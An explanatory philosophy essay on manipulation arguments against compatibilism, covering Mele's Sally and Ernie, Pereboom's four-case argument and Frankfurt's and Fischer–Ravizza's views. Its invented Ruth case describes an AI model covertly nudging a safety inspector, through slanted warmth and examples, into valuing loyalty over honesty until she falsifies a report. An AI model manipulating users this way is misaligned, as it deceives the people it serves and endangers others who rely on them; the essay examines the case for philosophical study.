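# Covert shaping of a person's values and the manipulation argument against compatibilism

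## What has to be judged, and the concepts it needs

People get their values from parents, friends, books, work and chance, and hardly anyone thinks this excuses them when they behave badly. Covert value shaping is a special case in which someone or something changes what a person cares about without the person knowing. Philosophers have argued about such changes mostly through thought experiments. These bear on whether a person with engineered values deserves blame for acting on them, and on whether anyone deserves blame if the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do.

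*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, introduces the subject with a pair of stories by the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, though he felt some reluctance. He freely set out to get rid of that reluctance, and Mele stipulates that he was morally responsible for doing so. He succeeded, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

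Sweet Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on Earth. Her character ruled out doing anyone serious harm, or even wanting to. While she slept, a team of psychologists who had worked out how Chuck's mind works erased her conflicting values and gave her his. They left her memory intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she had always found unpleasant. She thinks it over and finds that the desire fits everything else she now values. She sees no good reason to spare him as long as she can get away with killing him, and she kills him that afternoon.

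"Values" here has the thin meaning given in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025). A person values something if she is drawn to it and believes it is good. A smoker who longs for a cigarette but thinks smoking is bad does not value smoking in this sense. So the psychologists gave Sally an urge and also changed her view of what is worth doing.

When they kill, Chuck and Sally have much the same values, and they may be equally able to weigh reasons and deliberate. Yet De Marco and Cyr report that many people judge Chuck responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers. If those people are right, the difference must lie in how each of them came to be that way. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, however, held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that is well integrated with the rest of his mind, then as far as his responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got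 that way."

Another question is whether the woman who woke up is still Sally. If she is not, Sally killed nobody and there is nothing to excuse. Some philosophers have raised this worry, while others, including Mele, have argued that a person can survive such a change. The worry is much weaker when the change is smaller than Sally's.

### Responsibility and its two conditions

A person is morally responsible for an act, in the sense that matters here, if she deserves blame or praise for it because she knowingly did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* sets aside two other senses of "responsible". One is having a duty, as a parent has a responsibility to feed a child. The other is merely being a cause. If someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect, she caused it, but it does not follow that she deserves blame.

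Whether blaming someone would do any good is a separate question. The philosopher Moritz Schlick thought in 1930 that asking who is responsible only means asking where punishment or reward should be applied to be effective. On his view, Chuck and Sally are more or less alike in responsibility if punishment would influence them both. Critics object that this view can license treating people as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent, if the effects are good enough. Desert, by contrast, depends on the person and the past act, and philosophers call it basic when it does not depend on the benefits of blaming. The police may have excellent reasons to lock Sally up regardless of what she deserves, because she still has Chuck's values.

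Most philosophers put two conditions on responsibility. The freedom condition (also called the control condition) requires that the person had enough control over what she did. The knowledge condition requires that she was suitably aware of what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to fail the knowledge condition. If instead he knew what the button did but somebody shoved his hand against it, he lacked control. Either way he has an excuse, meaning a consideration that blocks blame for a wrong act.

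The candidates for what a person must be aware of are the act itself, its moral significance, its consequences and, more controversially, the availability of some alternative. Moral significance is the hardest of these to apply to people with altered values. Some philosophers hold that John is to blame only if he believes that what he is doing is wrong. Others think it is enough that he knows about the features that make it wrong, for instance that Mary will get hurt. Sally knows that she is killing George, but she may no longer believe that killing him is wrong. On the stricter view she might therefore plead ignorance without mentioning the psychologists, but Chuck might plead ignorance too.

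The obvious reply is that Chuck's blindness is his own doing. This reply relies on the distinction between direct and derivative responsibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains by timing. A person is directly responsible if she meets all the conditions for responsibility when she acts. She is derivatively responsible if she fails some of them at that moment but her responsibility traces back to a suitable earlier time when she met them. In Mele's example, a drunk driver accidentally kills a pedestrian, and his responsibility traces back to something he did earlier, such as drinking before he drove. John's ignorance could work the same way. If he ignored a sign above the button saying that it starts the treadmill, he may be to blame for not knowing, and most philosophers think that blameworthy ignorance excuses only partly,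 if at all.

Chuck can be responsible both for killing Don and for having turned himself into a willing killer. Sally did nothing comparable beforehand, since she neither hired the psychologists nor agreed to let them in. De Marco and Cyr add that hardly anyone in debates about manipulation disputes the knowledge condition, so if Sally is not directly responsible, the usual diagnosis is that she lacked freedom. That diagnosis is not obviously right, because she did what she wanted, for reasons she accepted, and nobody threatened her.

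### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, the state of the universe a thousand years ago, together with the laws, already settled what Sally would have for breakfast. Her choice can still make a difference, because past events lead to her having toast by causing her to choose it.

Compatibilists think that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world. Schlick, a compatibilist, relied on the difference between causation and compulsion. On his view, a man is unfree if he is in chains, or if someone forces him at gunpoint to do what he otherwise would not. Suppose two shop assistants in a deterministic world each empty the till, one because a robber is pointing a gun at her and the other because she would like the money. The past and the laws of nature determined both acts, but only the first assistant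 was compelled, so a compatibilist of Schlick's kind sees no reason to excuse the second.

Incompatibilists think that if determinism is true, the second assistant is not to blame either. Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known argument for a conclusion of this kind. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. As Cyr explains in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, some incompatibilists believe that people are responsible for at least some of what they do (philosophers call them libertarians, with no reference to politics), while others believe that nobody is ever responsible for anything.

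Mele defines compatibilism as the view that in some possible world determinism is true and at least one being is morally responsible for something. A compatibilist can therefore consistently excuse Sally and many other people. Sally's case is also a problem for people who reject compatibilism, because in some versions the manipulated person's decision is not determined and she still seems to many people to have an excuse.

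### Three questions that get run together

Whether the shaped person has an excuse is a question about one person and one act. The answer may be a matter of degree, since someone can deserve less blame than usual but still deserve some. Whether anyone has wronged her is a separate question. Cyr retells another of Mele's stories, in which a professor cannot persuade a student called Beth to give up her hobbies and friends for her studies, so he has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. Beth then drops out of a camping trip to study, and her friends are offended. Cyr says that Beth has clearly been wronged. It is still an open question whether her friends may blame her for letting them down.

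Whether excusing Sally would also excuse everyone in a deterministic world depends on why she is excused. If it is because her values came from causes beyond her control, everyone else would be excused too, since in a deterministic world everyone's values ultimately come from such causes. If it is because of something peculiar to what happened that night, ordinary people may be as responsible as they ever were. Incompatibilists have built a formal argument on the suspicion that no such peculiarity can be found, but they need to defend that suspicion.

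In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) deny that someone who traces Sally's excuse to the psychologists who manipulated her must treat blame as a fixed quantity that passes from her to them. Ordinary cases also suggest that blame is not fixed in this way. A man who hires a killer is guilty of murder, and the killer is no less guilty for having been paid.

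The temptation can still distort judgement. Some philosophers suspect that people excuse Sally mainly because they are angry with the psychologists. De Marco and Cyr offer a way to check this with a case that has no manipulator. A woman as sweet as Sally undergoes much the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm over her house, and then kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses her cannot be doing so out of anger at a manipulator. If they are right to excuse her, a person can have an excuse even when nobody else is to blame.

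### Ruth

Sally's change happens overnight, through direct interference with her mind. In the next case, also invented, the influence is slow and happens through conversation.

> Ruth is a safety inspector, honest by long habit and by her own effort. For 18 months she talks every day with an AI assistant about her work and the people she works with. Whenever she puts loyalty before honesty, it replies more warmly and picks examples that favour the same ranking, such as a friend who kept quiet or a crew that stuck together. It tells her nothing false, and she does not notice the pattern. She comes to rank loyalty above honesty, and on reflection she endorses this ranking. Then she falsifies a safety report to protect a colleague, which she would have refused to do 18 months earlier.

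We stipulate that Ruth knows the report is false and that other people will rely on it, so she meets the knowledge condition on all but its strictest reading. We also stipulate that nobody has threatened her and that the conversations changed her ranking. How anyone could establish such a change in a real person is a separate difficulty.

Ruth looks harder to excuse than Sally. The change took a year and a half and affected only one ranking, so nobody will say she had become a different person by the time she signed the report. She also took part in the change by answering, thinking things over and coming back the next day. Mele has proposed conditions under which a manipulated person is not responsible, but Ruth doesn't meet them, because they describe someone whose values were "suddenly and radically transformed" by very recent manipulation. She may still have an excuse, since Mele presents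 his conditions as sufficient for one and does not claim they are necessary.

Ruth's case also fits badly into the usual classification. Cyr distinguishes covert changes of character, like Beth's, from the more common kind of manipulation, which works by deceiving people or playing on their emotions, and distinguishes both from threats and nudges. The assistant did not lie to Ruth, but it did play on her feelings, if warmth counts as that, and the result was a change of character. Much will depend on whether the warmth and the slanted examples bypassed her own judgement or worked through it.

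The case has two variants, which differ in why the assistant favours loyalty. In variant (a), the operator, the company that runs the assistant, wanted users like Ruth to put loyalty first and set the assistant up to bring this about. In variant (b), nobody wanted this. The developers trained the assistant to keep people using it, and its warmth towards loyalty was a by-product. Ruth reads exactly the same words in both variants, so if she has an excuse in only one, the reason cannot be anything that happened in her head.

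Variant (b) involves no plan to change Ruth's values, but it is not much like a storm either, since the training favoured whatever kept users talking. The closest case in the literature may be a robotic tutor that the philosopher Gideon Yaffe discusses. Yaffe holds that manipulation takes away freedom because the manipulator keeps track of how the victim is developing and would push him back if he strayed. De Marco and Cyr note that, for Yaffe, such tracking usually comes with an intention but need not.

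In the open-argument variant, the assistant tells Ruth that it will argue for putting loyalty first, then gives its reasons. She can dispute them, look up objections, or close the window. After 18 months she has the same ranking and falsifies the same report. Most people will presumably blame her. Anyone who blames her here but excuses her in the covert variants needs to explain what she lost through the secrecy or the slant. If she is excused here too, the same reasoning may also excuse anyone who was ever talked into anything.

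The tests cover Ruth's state of mind when she signed the report, then how she acquired her ranking, and then who or what shaped it and with what intention. If an excuse passes these tests, the next question is whether it would also excuse everyone in a deterministic world. The discussion then covers the evidence that an AI system can change someone's values at all, and who is responsible for the report if Ruth is not.

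## The argument that any verdict must answer

Suppose a colleague says Ruth is not to blame for the false report, because she never chose the influences that changed her mind about loyalty. Incompatibilists use stories about engineered people to argue that, in a deterministic world, a similar excuse would apply to everyone.

### Engineered people as counterexamples

Compatibilists hold that an act can be free even if it was determined, so they need to explain what makes such an act free. On a simple account, a person acts freely if she does what she wants and nothing stops her. Richard Taylor attacked this account in his *Metaphysics* (1963). He imagined that a physiologist had wired him to a machine and could give him any volition by pressing a button. Taylor would then do what he willed, with nothing in his way. The simple account implies that he would be acting freely, but he looks more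 like a puppet.

A compatibilist can concede this and improve the account. Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a free agent must also want to be moved by the desire he acts on. Michael Slote's *Understanding Free Will* (1980) responds with the case of Robert, who is torn between two desires until a hypnotist secretly makes him want to be moved by one of them. Robert acts on that desire and never suspects anything. He now meets Frankfurt's condition, yet the hypnotist seems to have settled which desire he would act on.

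A counterexample of this kind refutes one theory at a time, and the compatibilist can reply by adding a condition. To show more than that the conditions proposed so far are not enough, an incompatibilist has to argue that no further condition would help. Taylor had already tried to argue this. Kristin Mickelson explains in her chapter of *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017) that he thought one could alter such a story "in perfectly realistic ways" until it matched familiar cases.

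Robert Kane, a libertarian, uses the term "covert non-constraining control" for the kind of control that makes these stories troubling. The controller arranges what people want, so that they willingly do what he intends without knowing that he is behind it. By contrast, someone who threatens people or locks them up controls them against their will. Kane's example is the planned community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948). Frazier, one of its designers, has seen to it that the members grow up wanting only what they can have and do. Nobody there has to be forced to do anything, and Frazier calls it the freest place on earth. Kane grants that the members have freedom of action, because they can do as they want, but denies that they have freedom of the will, because somebody else has planned what they want.

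A compatibilist who relies on the difference between causation and compulsion has trouble saying what is wrong in Walden Two, since nobody there is compelled. Ruth's situation in variant (a) is similar on a smaller scale. But if planners take away people's freedom by fixing what they want, it is hard to see why people would be freer when natural causes fix it instead. Incompatibilists use this difficulty to argue against compatibilism in general.

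### The argument in premises

In outline, and leaving out the differences between versions, De Marco and Cyr state the manipulation argument like this:

1. The manipulated person in the story is not morally responsible for what she does.
2. There is no difference that matters to responsibility between her and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So an ordinary person in a deterministic world is not morally responsible for what he does.

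Premise 2 is the no-difference premise. The argument concerns direct responsibility only.

Some philosophers draw a weaker conclusion from such stories, for instance that the existing compatibilist theories are wrong, or that Frankfurt's is. Others draw a stronger one, that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world *because* it is deterministic. The two premises do not establish this, since they do not explain why the manipulated person has an excuse.

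It is hard to find a story that supports both premises at once. Sally's case makes it easy to believe that a manipulated person can have an excuse, because what the psychologists did to her was so drastic. But this also makes her unlike ordinary people, whose values nobody replaces overnight. A gentler story would make the manipulated person more like everyone else, but it would also make it less obvious that she has an excuse. Derk Pereboom tries to solve this problem with a series of cases that starts with intrusive manipulation and ends with ordinary life, while Mele tries to solve it with a single case.

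### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom believes nobody is ever responsible in the basic desert sense. He thinks determinism rules out this responsibility and that the indeterminism we could plausibly hope for would not restore it. His four-case argument deals with determinism. Gregg Caruso sets out the 2014 version in his *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman named White for his own advantage, and he succeeds. His reasoning and decision take the same form in his brain across the cases, and only the earlier causes differ.

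Pereboom also stipulates that, in all four cases, Plum meets all the main conditions that compatibilists had proposed for acting freely.

| Condition | Who proposed it | How Plum meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The act is in character | David Hume | Selfish reasons generally weigh heavily with him |
| No irresistible desire forces him to act | Hume | His desire to kill White is not irresistible |
| His will agrees with his higher-order desires | Harry Frankfurt | He wills to murder her and wants to will it |
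| His reasoning responds to reasons | John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza | He would have decided against it if he had expected much worse consequences for himself |
| He can guide his conduct by moral reasons | Jay Wallace | He usually does the moral thing when the selfish reasons against it are weak |

None of these conditions concerns how Plum came to be the way he is. Some compatibilists think this history matters, and Pereboom has to deal with their conditions separately.

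In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states remotely. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will deterministically cause him to decide to kill White. Plum often reasons selfishly anyway, but without the button he would not have been selfish enough to kill her. Pereboom finds it intuitive that Plum is not responsible. The neuroscientists have not changed what Plum values, at least not in any lasting way, so this is not a case of covert value shaping in the sense that matters for Ruth.

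In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, so that he will go through the same reasoning as in Case 1 and kill White when the occasion comes. Otherwise he is like an ordinary human being. Pereboom argues that it would be unprincipled to excuse Plum in Case 1 and blame him here merely because more time has passed. He thinks it does not matter whether the neuroscientists acted a few seconds or forty years before the decision.

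Case 3 has no neuroscientists. Plum grows up in a community that encourages self-interest and violence more than ours does, though morality has a place there too. Its training determines how he reasons, and is over before he is able to prevent or change it. In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (2010), Mickelson, writing as Demetriou, takes Pereboom to expect that people will at first hold this Plum responsible. They then have to explain why they do not hold him responsible in Case 2, since the community has done gradually what the neuroscientists did there with a program.

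In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything. He reasons just as egoistically as before, and he kills White. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible here either.

These steps rest on the principle that we should treat like cases alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* points out. Pereboom claims that none of the differences between the cases bears on responsibility, and he challenges compatibilists to name one that does. He does not rely on the differences being small, so his argument avoids the objection that many small differences can add up to a large one, as they do when a child grows into an adult. Someone who thinks that responsibility comes in degrees could answer that Plum has a little more of it in each successive case, but she would still have to say which feature of each new case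 gives him more.

Ruth's situation does not match any case in this series. She is more like Plum in Cases 2 and 3 than in Case 1, in that the assistant changed her standing way of weighing loyalty against honesty. But Plum's training ended before he was old enough to do anything about it, while Ruth was an adult who could have closed the window at any time, which counts in favour of blaming her. One consideration against blame is that she lost a settled commitment to honesty that she had built partly by her own effort. Pereboom never says that Plum had such a commitment.

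### Why Pereboom argues to the best explanation

A compatibilist is most likely to resist the last step, from Case 3 to Case 4. Other people shape Plum in the first three cases, but nobody does so in the fourth. William Lycan had already said that we object to Taylor's examples because the victim is another person's puppet. He suggested that a compatibilist could simply require that nobody has manipulated the agent in this way, though he knew this might look ad hoc.

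Pereboom answers by imagining a machine that comes into existence by chance, with no intelligent designer, and does to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists did. If Plum still seems to have an excuse, that excuse cannot depend on there being a manipulator. Compatibilists might extend the requirement to cover machines, but Pereboom sees no reason to accept the extended requirement except that it gives them the result they want.

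De Marco and Cyr's example of an electromagnetic storm has the same purpose, and it also bears on Ruth's case. In variant (b), nobody wanted her to put loyalty first. Anyone who thinks Plum is still excused when the machine is accidental cannot deny Ruth an excuse merely because no one intended the change, but this does not show that she has one.

Having set the manipulators aside, Pereboom says that in each of the first three cases, a deterministic process starting from factors beyond Plum's control produced his decision. He argues that this best explains why Plum is not responsible in those cases. Since the same explanation applies equally to Case 4, he concludes that Plum is not responsible there either.

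Philosophers disagree about whether the argument needs this step. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) says that Pereboom uses it to extend the verdict to Case 4, against people who think the manipulators make the difference. Matheson thinks the mindless machine example already answers their objection. If Plum is excused even without a manipulator, and nothing else separates him from Plum in Case 4, compatibilism is false whatever the explanation. Mickelson has argued that anyone who wants to pinpoint what takes away responsibility needs an explanation. Matheson allows that this might be true, but replies that an incompatibilist can refute compatibilism without pinpointing it.

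For someone who has to judge Ruth, the explanation matters more than this dispute suggests, because it determines who else has the same excuse. Pereboom's explanation also has competitors. De Marco and Cyr describe a variation in which the manipulated person has a small chance of fainting just before she decides. She doesn't faint, and she goes ahead. Her decision was not determined, but she still seems to have an excuse. This makes Pereboom's explanation look less like the best one, because a good explanation ought to cover both versions. It doesn't prove that determinism is harmless, since a person could have one excuse in a deterministic world and another elsewhere.

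Mickelson and Neil Levy have proposed that the threat to responsibility comes from luck in a person's make-up, which nobody controls, rather than from determinism. If they are right, libertarians have as much to worry about as compatibilists. Another reply, Michael McKenna's, accepts that the four cases are alike and reasons from the last to the first.

### Why Pereboom rewrote Case 1

Pereboom first published the four-case argument in 1995, but for many years critics mostly discussed the version in his 2001 book. The manipulation in Case 1 was much more intrusive in that version. Neuroscientists had created Plum, and while he reasoned about White they were "directly producing his every state from moment to moment". Yet Plum was also supposed to be able to regulate his own behaviour.

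Demetriou objects that Plum and the neuroscientists cannot both be in control. If the neuroscientists only pass on what Plum's own states would have caused anyway, they make no difference to what he does, and a compatibilist can reasonably hold him responsible. But if they make him think and act differently from how he would have without them, they produce all his thoughts, and none of his thoughts produces the next. In an ordinary person in a deterministic world, earlier thoughts help to cause later ones. Demetriou concludes that manipulation of this kind suppresses Plum's agency. Any compatibilist can therefore excuse Plum without having to excuse anyone in Case 4.

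Matheson replies that the neuroscientists need not cut Plum's thoughts off from one another. They could start him reasoning egoistically, monitor him, and step in only when one thought would not quite be enough to bring about the next. A friend does something similar when she keeps badgering us to do what we have already half decided on. Matheson points out that one thought never brings about the next entirely by itself, because the world around us always contributes something. An interruption doesn't destroy a person's agency either. Someone who hears his window being smashed stops thinking about philosophy and starts thinking about burglars, but he is as much an agent as before. Matheson is a compatibilist, but he finds he can't hold Plum responsible on this reading of the case.

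By then Pereboom had already rewritten it. Matheson says he did so because of Demetriou's objection. In the 2014 version, the neuroscientists press a button before Plum starts to reason, which strengthens a tendency he already has. They no longer create him or manage his thoughts one by one. Matheson traces the button to Seth Shabo, who described an "ego button" in 2010. Only the technology has changed since. In a passage from 2024 that De Marco and Cyr quote, the neuroscientists use optogenetic stimulation, which controls nerve cells with light, instead of something like radio.

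The new version avoids Demetriou's objection, but Matheson thinks it makes the argument much weaker. This Plum already tends to reason selfishly and sometimes acts on that reasoning. A motivational poster telling him to "just do it" might have had the same effect as the button, and a compatibilist would not excuse him for having seen a poster. Matheson compares one of Mele's cases, in which someone manipulates Carl into acting on his fairly strong desires for snacks. Mele thinks Carl is responsible for eating the snacks. Andrei Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) renews the attack on Case 1 over how much a button affects a person's reasoning.

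If the two versions fail, they fail for opposite reasons. Plum clearly has an excuse when the neuroscientists control his every thought, but he is no longer much like the rest of us. The version in which they only press a button makes him more like us, but it is less clear that he has an excuse.

Mickelson notes that Pereboom is willing to start from Case 2 if Case 1 fails. In Case 2, nobody interferes with Plum's thinking once his life is under way, so a compatibilist cannot object that the neuroscientists interrupted it.

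Some compatibilists would stop the argument at this point. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes Fischer as holding that Plum is responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1. For responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza require both that the agent's reasoning respond to reasons and that the mechanism behind the decision be the agent's own. Fischer thinks the mechanism is not Plum's own when the neuroscientists intervene directly. Pereboom admits that he had neglected this part of their theory. If Fischer is right, the difference between seconds and decades is more than a matter of time, because over decades a person can make his way of reasoning his own.

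### Diana and Ernie

Mele's best-known manipulation case, published in 2006, leaves out direct intervention. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, and it develops into a boy called Ernie. Diana knows from the state of the universe and its laws that Ernie will do something thirty years later that brings about the event. She never interferes again, and Ernie grows up and does what she planned.

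De Marco and Cyr report that many people will think Ernie is not responsible for the act. The zygote argument combines this judgment with the premise that the way Ernie came into existence does not differ in any relevant respect from the way anyone does in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Cases like Ernie's are original-design cases, in which someone plans a person's whole life before birth. In mid-life cases, such as Sally's and Ruth's, someone alters a person who already exists. Pereboom's series contains both kinds, since the neuroscientists intervene on an adult in Case 1 and at the beginning of a life in Case 2.

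Mid-life cases give a compatibilist several possible explanations of why the manipulated person is not responsible. Sally lost values she already had, had no chance to assess the new ones before she acquired them, and acted on them within a day. None of these facts is true of a person with a normal upbringing, even in a deterministic world.

None of them is true of Ernie either. He did not exist before Diana acted, so she had no earlier values to erase. He got his values as other children do, and he had thirty years to think about them and change his mind. De Marco and Cyr note that views based on bypassing cannot distinguish him from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, because Diana had finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

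In a second deterministic universe with no goddess, a woman could conceive a zygote exactly like Ernie's in the ordinary way, in identical surroundings. The two boys would have the same thoughts and make the same choices for thirty years. The only difference is that somebody foresaw and wanted what Ernie would do, so a compatibilist who excuses him but not his double has to base the excuse on that difference. Saying that we excuse Ernie only because we blame Diana does not help, since Mele suggests that we can imagine her "stark raving mad" and so not responsible herself.

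Compatibilism, as Mele defines it, is a claim about what is possible, so the case matters even though nobody could do what Diana does. No company that trains an AI system, for example, knows the complete state of the universe or could predict what one particular user will do in thirty years. Matheson makes a similar point about objections to Case 1. Compatibilists usually want conditions that are necessary and sufficient as a matter of concept, so a case only has to be conceivable to test them.

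A better objection is that Ernie may be responsible after all. His case lacks everything that made Sally's unusual, and so lacks most of what made her look like a victim. If Ernie's neighbours learned after thirty years how his zygote came about, they would not obviously have to forgive him for everything he had done to them. Fischer accepts this verdict on initial-design cases. Pereboom compares these cases to Leibniz's theological determinism, on which God determines everything at the outset. Many religious believers have thought that God planned every human life and that sinners still deserve blame. They may have been wrong, but an incompatibilist cannot assume that they were.

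Matheson describes Mele as agnostic between compatibilism and incompatibilism, so it would be a mistake to treat the zygote argument as Mele's own proof of incompatibilism. He can regard the argument as a serious challenge and still leave open whether Ernie has an excuse.

### What a verdict has to choose between

The hard-line reply denies that the manipulated person has an excuse. This is much easier to accept for Ernie than for Sally. Someone who gives this reply in every case has to say that Sally deserves blame for killing George.

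Another option, the soft-line reply, is to deny the no-difference premise. This lets a compatibilist excuse Sally and still blame shop assistants who rob the till, but the compatibilist has to say what the difference is. De Marco and Cyr describe the worry that, whatever difference is proposed, an incompatibilist may be able to invent another manipulated person who lacks it and still seems to have an excuse. Ernie's case shows how this might work against conditions that fit Sally.

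A compatibilist can reply differently to different cases. Fischer gives a soft-line reply to Case 1 and a hard-line reply to Case 2, which is consistent as long as the feature that excuses Plum in Case 1 is missing in Case 2.

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. Someone who does so may still think that people are responsible, because she thinks determinism is false. She then needs another way to decide whether Ruth is responsible, since a lack of determinism does not by itself make a manipulated person responsible. Or she may agree with Pereboom that nobody is responsible in the basic desert sense. In that case, neither Ruth nor an inspector who took a bribe deserves blame for falsifying a report. Pereboom also has a forward-looking account of responsibility, so he can still treat the two inspectors differently if, for example, one is more likely to falsify another report, but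 he cannot say that only one of them deserves blame.

Ruth's colleague said that she isn't to blame because she never chose what shaped her. Ernie didn't choose what shaped him either, and if the world is deterministic, neither did the inspector who took the bribe. The colleague could say instead that Ruth had a settled commitment to honesty and lost it through an influence she had no fair chance to notice. That would not excuse Ernie, who never lost any values to Diana, or the other inspector, if he had always been willing to take bribes. But it is a soft-line reply, and the colleague would have to explain why such a loss matters if Ruth now reasons as well as she ever did and stands by her values.

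## Judging by the person's state of mind when acting

Ruth's colleague wants to excuse her because of something that happened before she signed the report. Some compatibilists, called internalists (or structuralists), would reply that it cannot matter. They hold that a person's responsibility for an act, in the words of Cyr's *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, "depends only on her psychological structure at that time". If they are right, nobody needs to review 18 months of conversations to decide whether Ruth is to blame.

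### Frankfurt's match between desires

Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, gives the example of someone who wants both to exercise now and to relax now. These are first-order desires, because they are desires to do something. She may also want to act on her desire to exercise, which is a second-order desire because it is about another desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually leads a person to act. She meets his condition if she has the will she wants to have. If she stays on the sofa, wishing she had acted on her desire to exercise, she doesn't meet it.

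Ruth wants to protect her colleague. She still values honesty, so she also has some desire to report the truth. The desire to protect him moves her, and on reflection she wants it to, so her desires at the two levels match. Frankfurt also wrote in 1971 that a person whose will is free must be free to make some other desire her will instead. Ruth seems to meet this condition too, at least as a compatibilist would understand it. She was under no compulsion, and she would have written an honest report if she had wanted to be moved by her desire to report the truth.

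Sally also passes, since she is wholeheartedly behind her desire to kill George. Many philosophers take this as a counterexample to Frankfurt's view. But Frankfurt had seen the implication and accepted it, because he held that it does not matter how a person came to be the way he is. He wrote that someone else might be responsible for the fact that a person has free will. De Marco and Cyr describe this as the hardest kind of hard-line reply, because on Frankfurt's view the manipulation does not even make Sally less blameworthy.

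Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody controls the character they start life with. If people could act freely only from a character they had controlled, nobody could perform a first free act, and so nobody could begin to take control of their character. Anyone who thinks ordinary people become free must therefore allow that some free acts come from a character the person did not control. Cyr illustrates this with a short story by Greg Egan, in which doctors repair a man's brain with a network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. The man worries that it was not really he who chose the woman he loves. He later reflects that everyone must make a life from what evolution, parents and chance have left them.

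This argument succeeds against anyone who thinks people must control their whole character to be responsible. It does not rule out a weaker requirement, such as that nobody has secretly replaced the person's existing values. A child acting freely for the first time meets that requirement, but Sally doesn't. We also blame small children very little, so even if Sally is like a child in this respect, that doesn't show she is as much to blame as Chuck.

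### Responsiveness to reasons

A person can fully endorse a desire and still be unable to respond to any reason against it. Many compatibilists therefore consider how her decision would have changed if her reasons had been different.

An older proposal was to ask whether the person would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna 2014) retells the standard objection. A woman has a phobia that makes her unable to choose to touch a red sweet. She would touch it if she chose to, so the older proposal implies that she is able to touch it, although she plainly isn't. Varying her reasons gives a better result. If she would leave the sweet alone even when a child was about to choke on it, her phobic behaviour is not responsive to reasons.

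Fischer and Ravizza apply the test to the process that actually produced the act, because of another of Frankfurt's thought experiments, published in 1969. Black wants Jones to shoot Smith and has secretly arranged to make him do it if he seems about to hold back. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the shooting, yet he seems responsible for it, because Black played no part in what he did. So in judging Jones, we leave Black out and consider how Jones's own deliberation would have gone if he had had other reasons.

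In outline, then, we hold fixed the way the person deliberated and imagine that she had a good reason to act differently. She must be able to recognise such reasons in a pattern that others can make sense of, and some of them must be moral. She must also act on a sufficient reason in at least some of these imagined situations. Fischer and Ravizza don't require her to do so every time, since otherwise nobody who knowingly acted badly would be responsible. The test is compatible with determinism, because the situations in which her reasons differ are ones with a slightly different past. (They add a condition about the person's history, which is a separate test.)

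Suppose Ruth's report says that a colleague tested an emergency valve when he actually forgot. She would have refused to cover for him if the valve had failed its previous test, if he had skipped the test to go home early, or if a regulator had been due to repeat the test the next day. These refusals make sense together, and the first rests on a moral reason, other people's safety, so she meets the condition.

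However, Ruth's responsiveness to reasons is weak exactly where the assistant influenced her. If the only reason against signing is that the report would be a lie, and the reason in favour is a friend's job, she may now hardly respond to the reason against. A test that covers many kinds of reasons can easily miss this. But many people have a similar weakness without having been manipulated. A headteacher may be scrupulously fair except when her own son is involved, and we still blame her if she changes his marks.

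De Marco and Cyr also discuss a more demanding view, which Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have defended in different forms. On this view, a responsible person must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Sally may well have lost that ability, so Wolf and Nelkin could excuse her without looking at her past. But Chuck may have lost it too, and they would then have to base his blame on what he did earlier. In a reversed version of Sally's case, the psychologists make Chuck as kind as Sally used to be, and he starts doing charitable things he would once have found unthinkable. He now has the ability, so on this view he should deserve praise, but many people think he deserves no more credit than Sally deserves blame. Ruth meets even this requirement if she would have reported a faulty valve because she did not want anyone to get hurt.

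When Ruth signs the report, she may be in exactly the same state of mind in every variant of her story. If so, an internalist must judge her the same way in each. This makes judging her much easier, but anyone who thinks the secrecy affected what she deserves must reject internalism.

### McKenna's reversal

McKenna thinks compatibilists should usually take the hard line when they can, though it is the less comfortable reply. He shares the worry that an incompatibilist can often get around a soft-line reply by changing the story. Compatibilists could prevent this only by giving a principled reason why nobody could deliberately reproduce the causes of an ordinary act in a deterministic world, and McKenna sees no convincing one. He therefore advises them to improve the story themselves until the manipulated person meets all their conditions, and then to resist the claim that he has an excuse.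 This advice suits someone like Frankfurt, whose conditions all concern the present, but it suits compatibilists less well if they require that nobody has manipulated the person, since no manipulation story can meet that condition.

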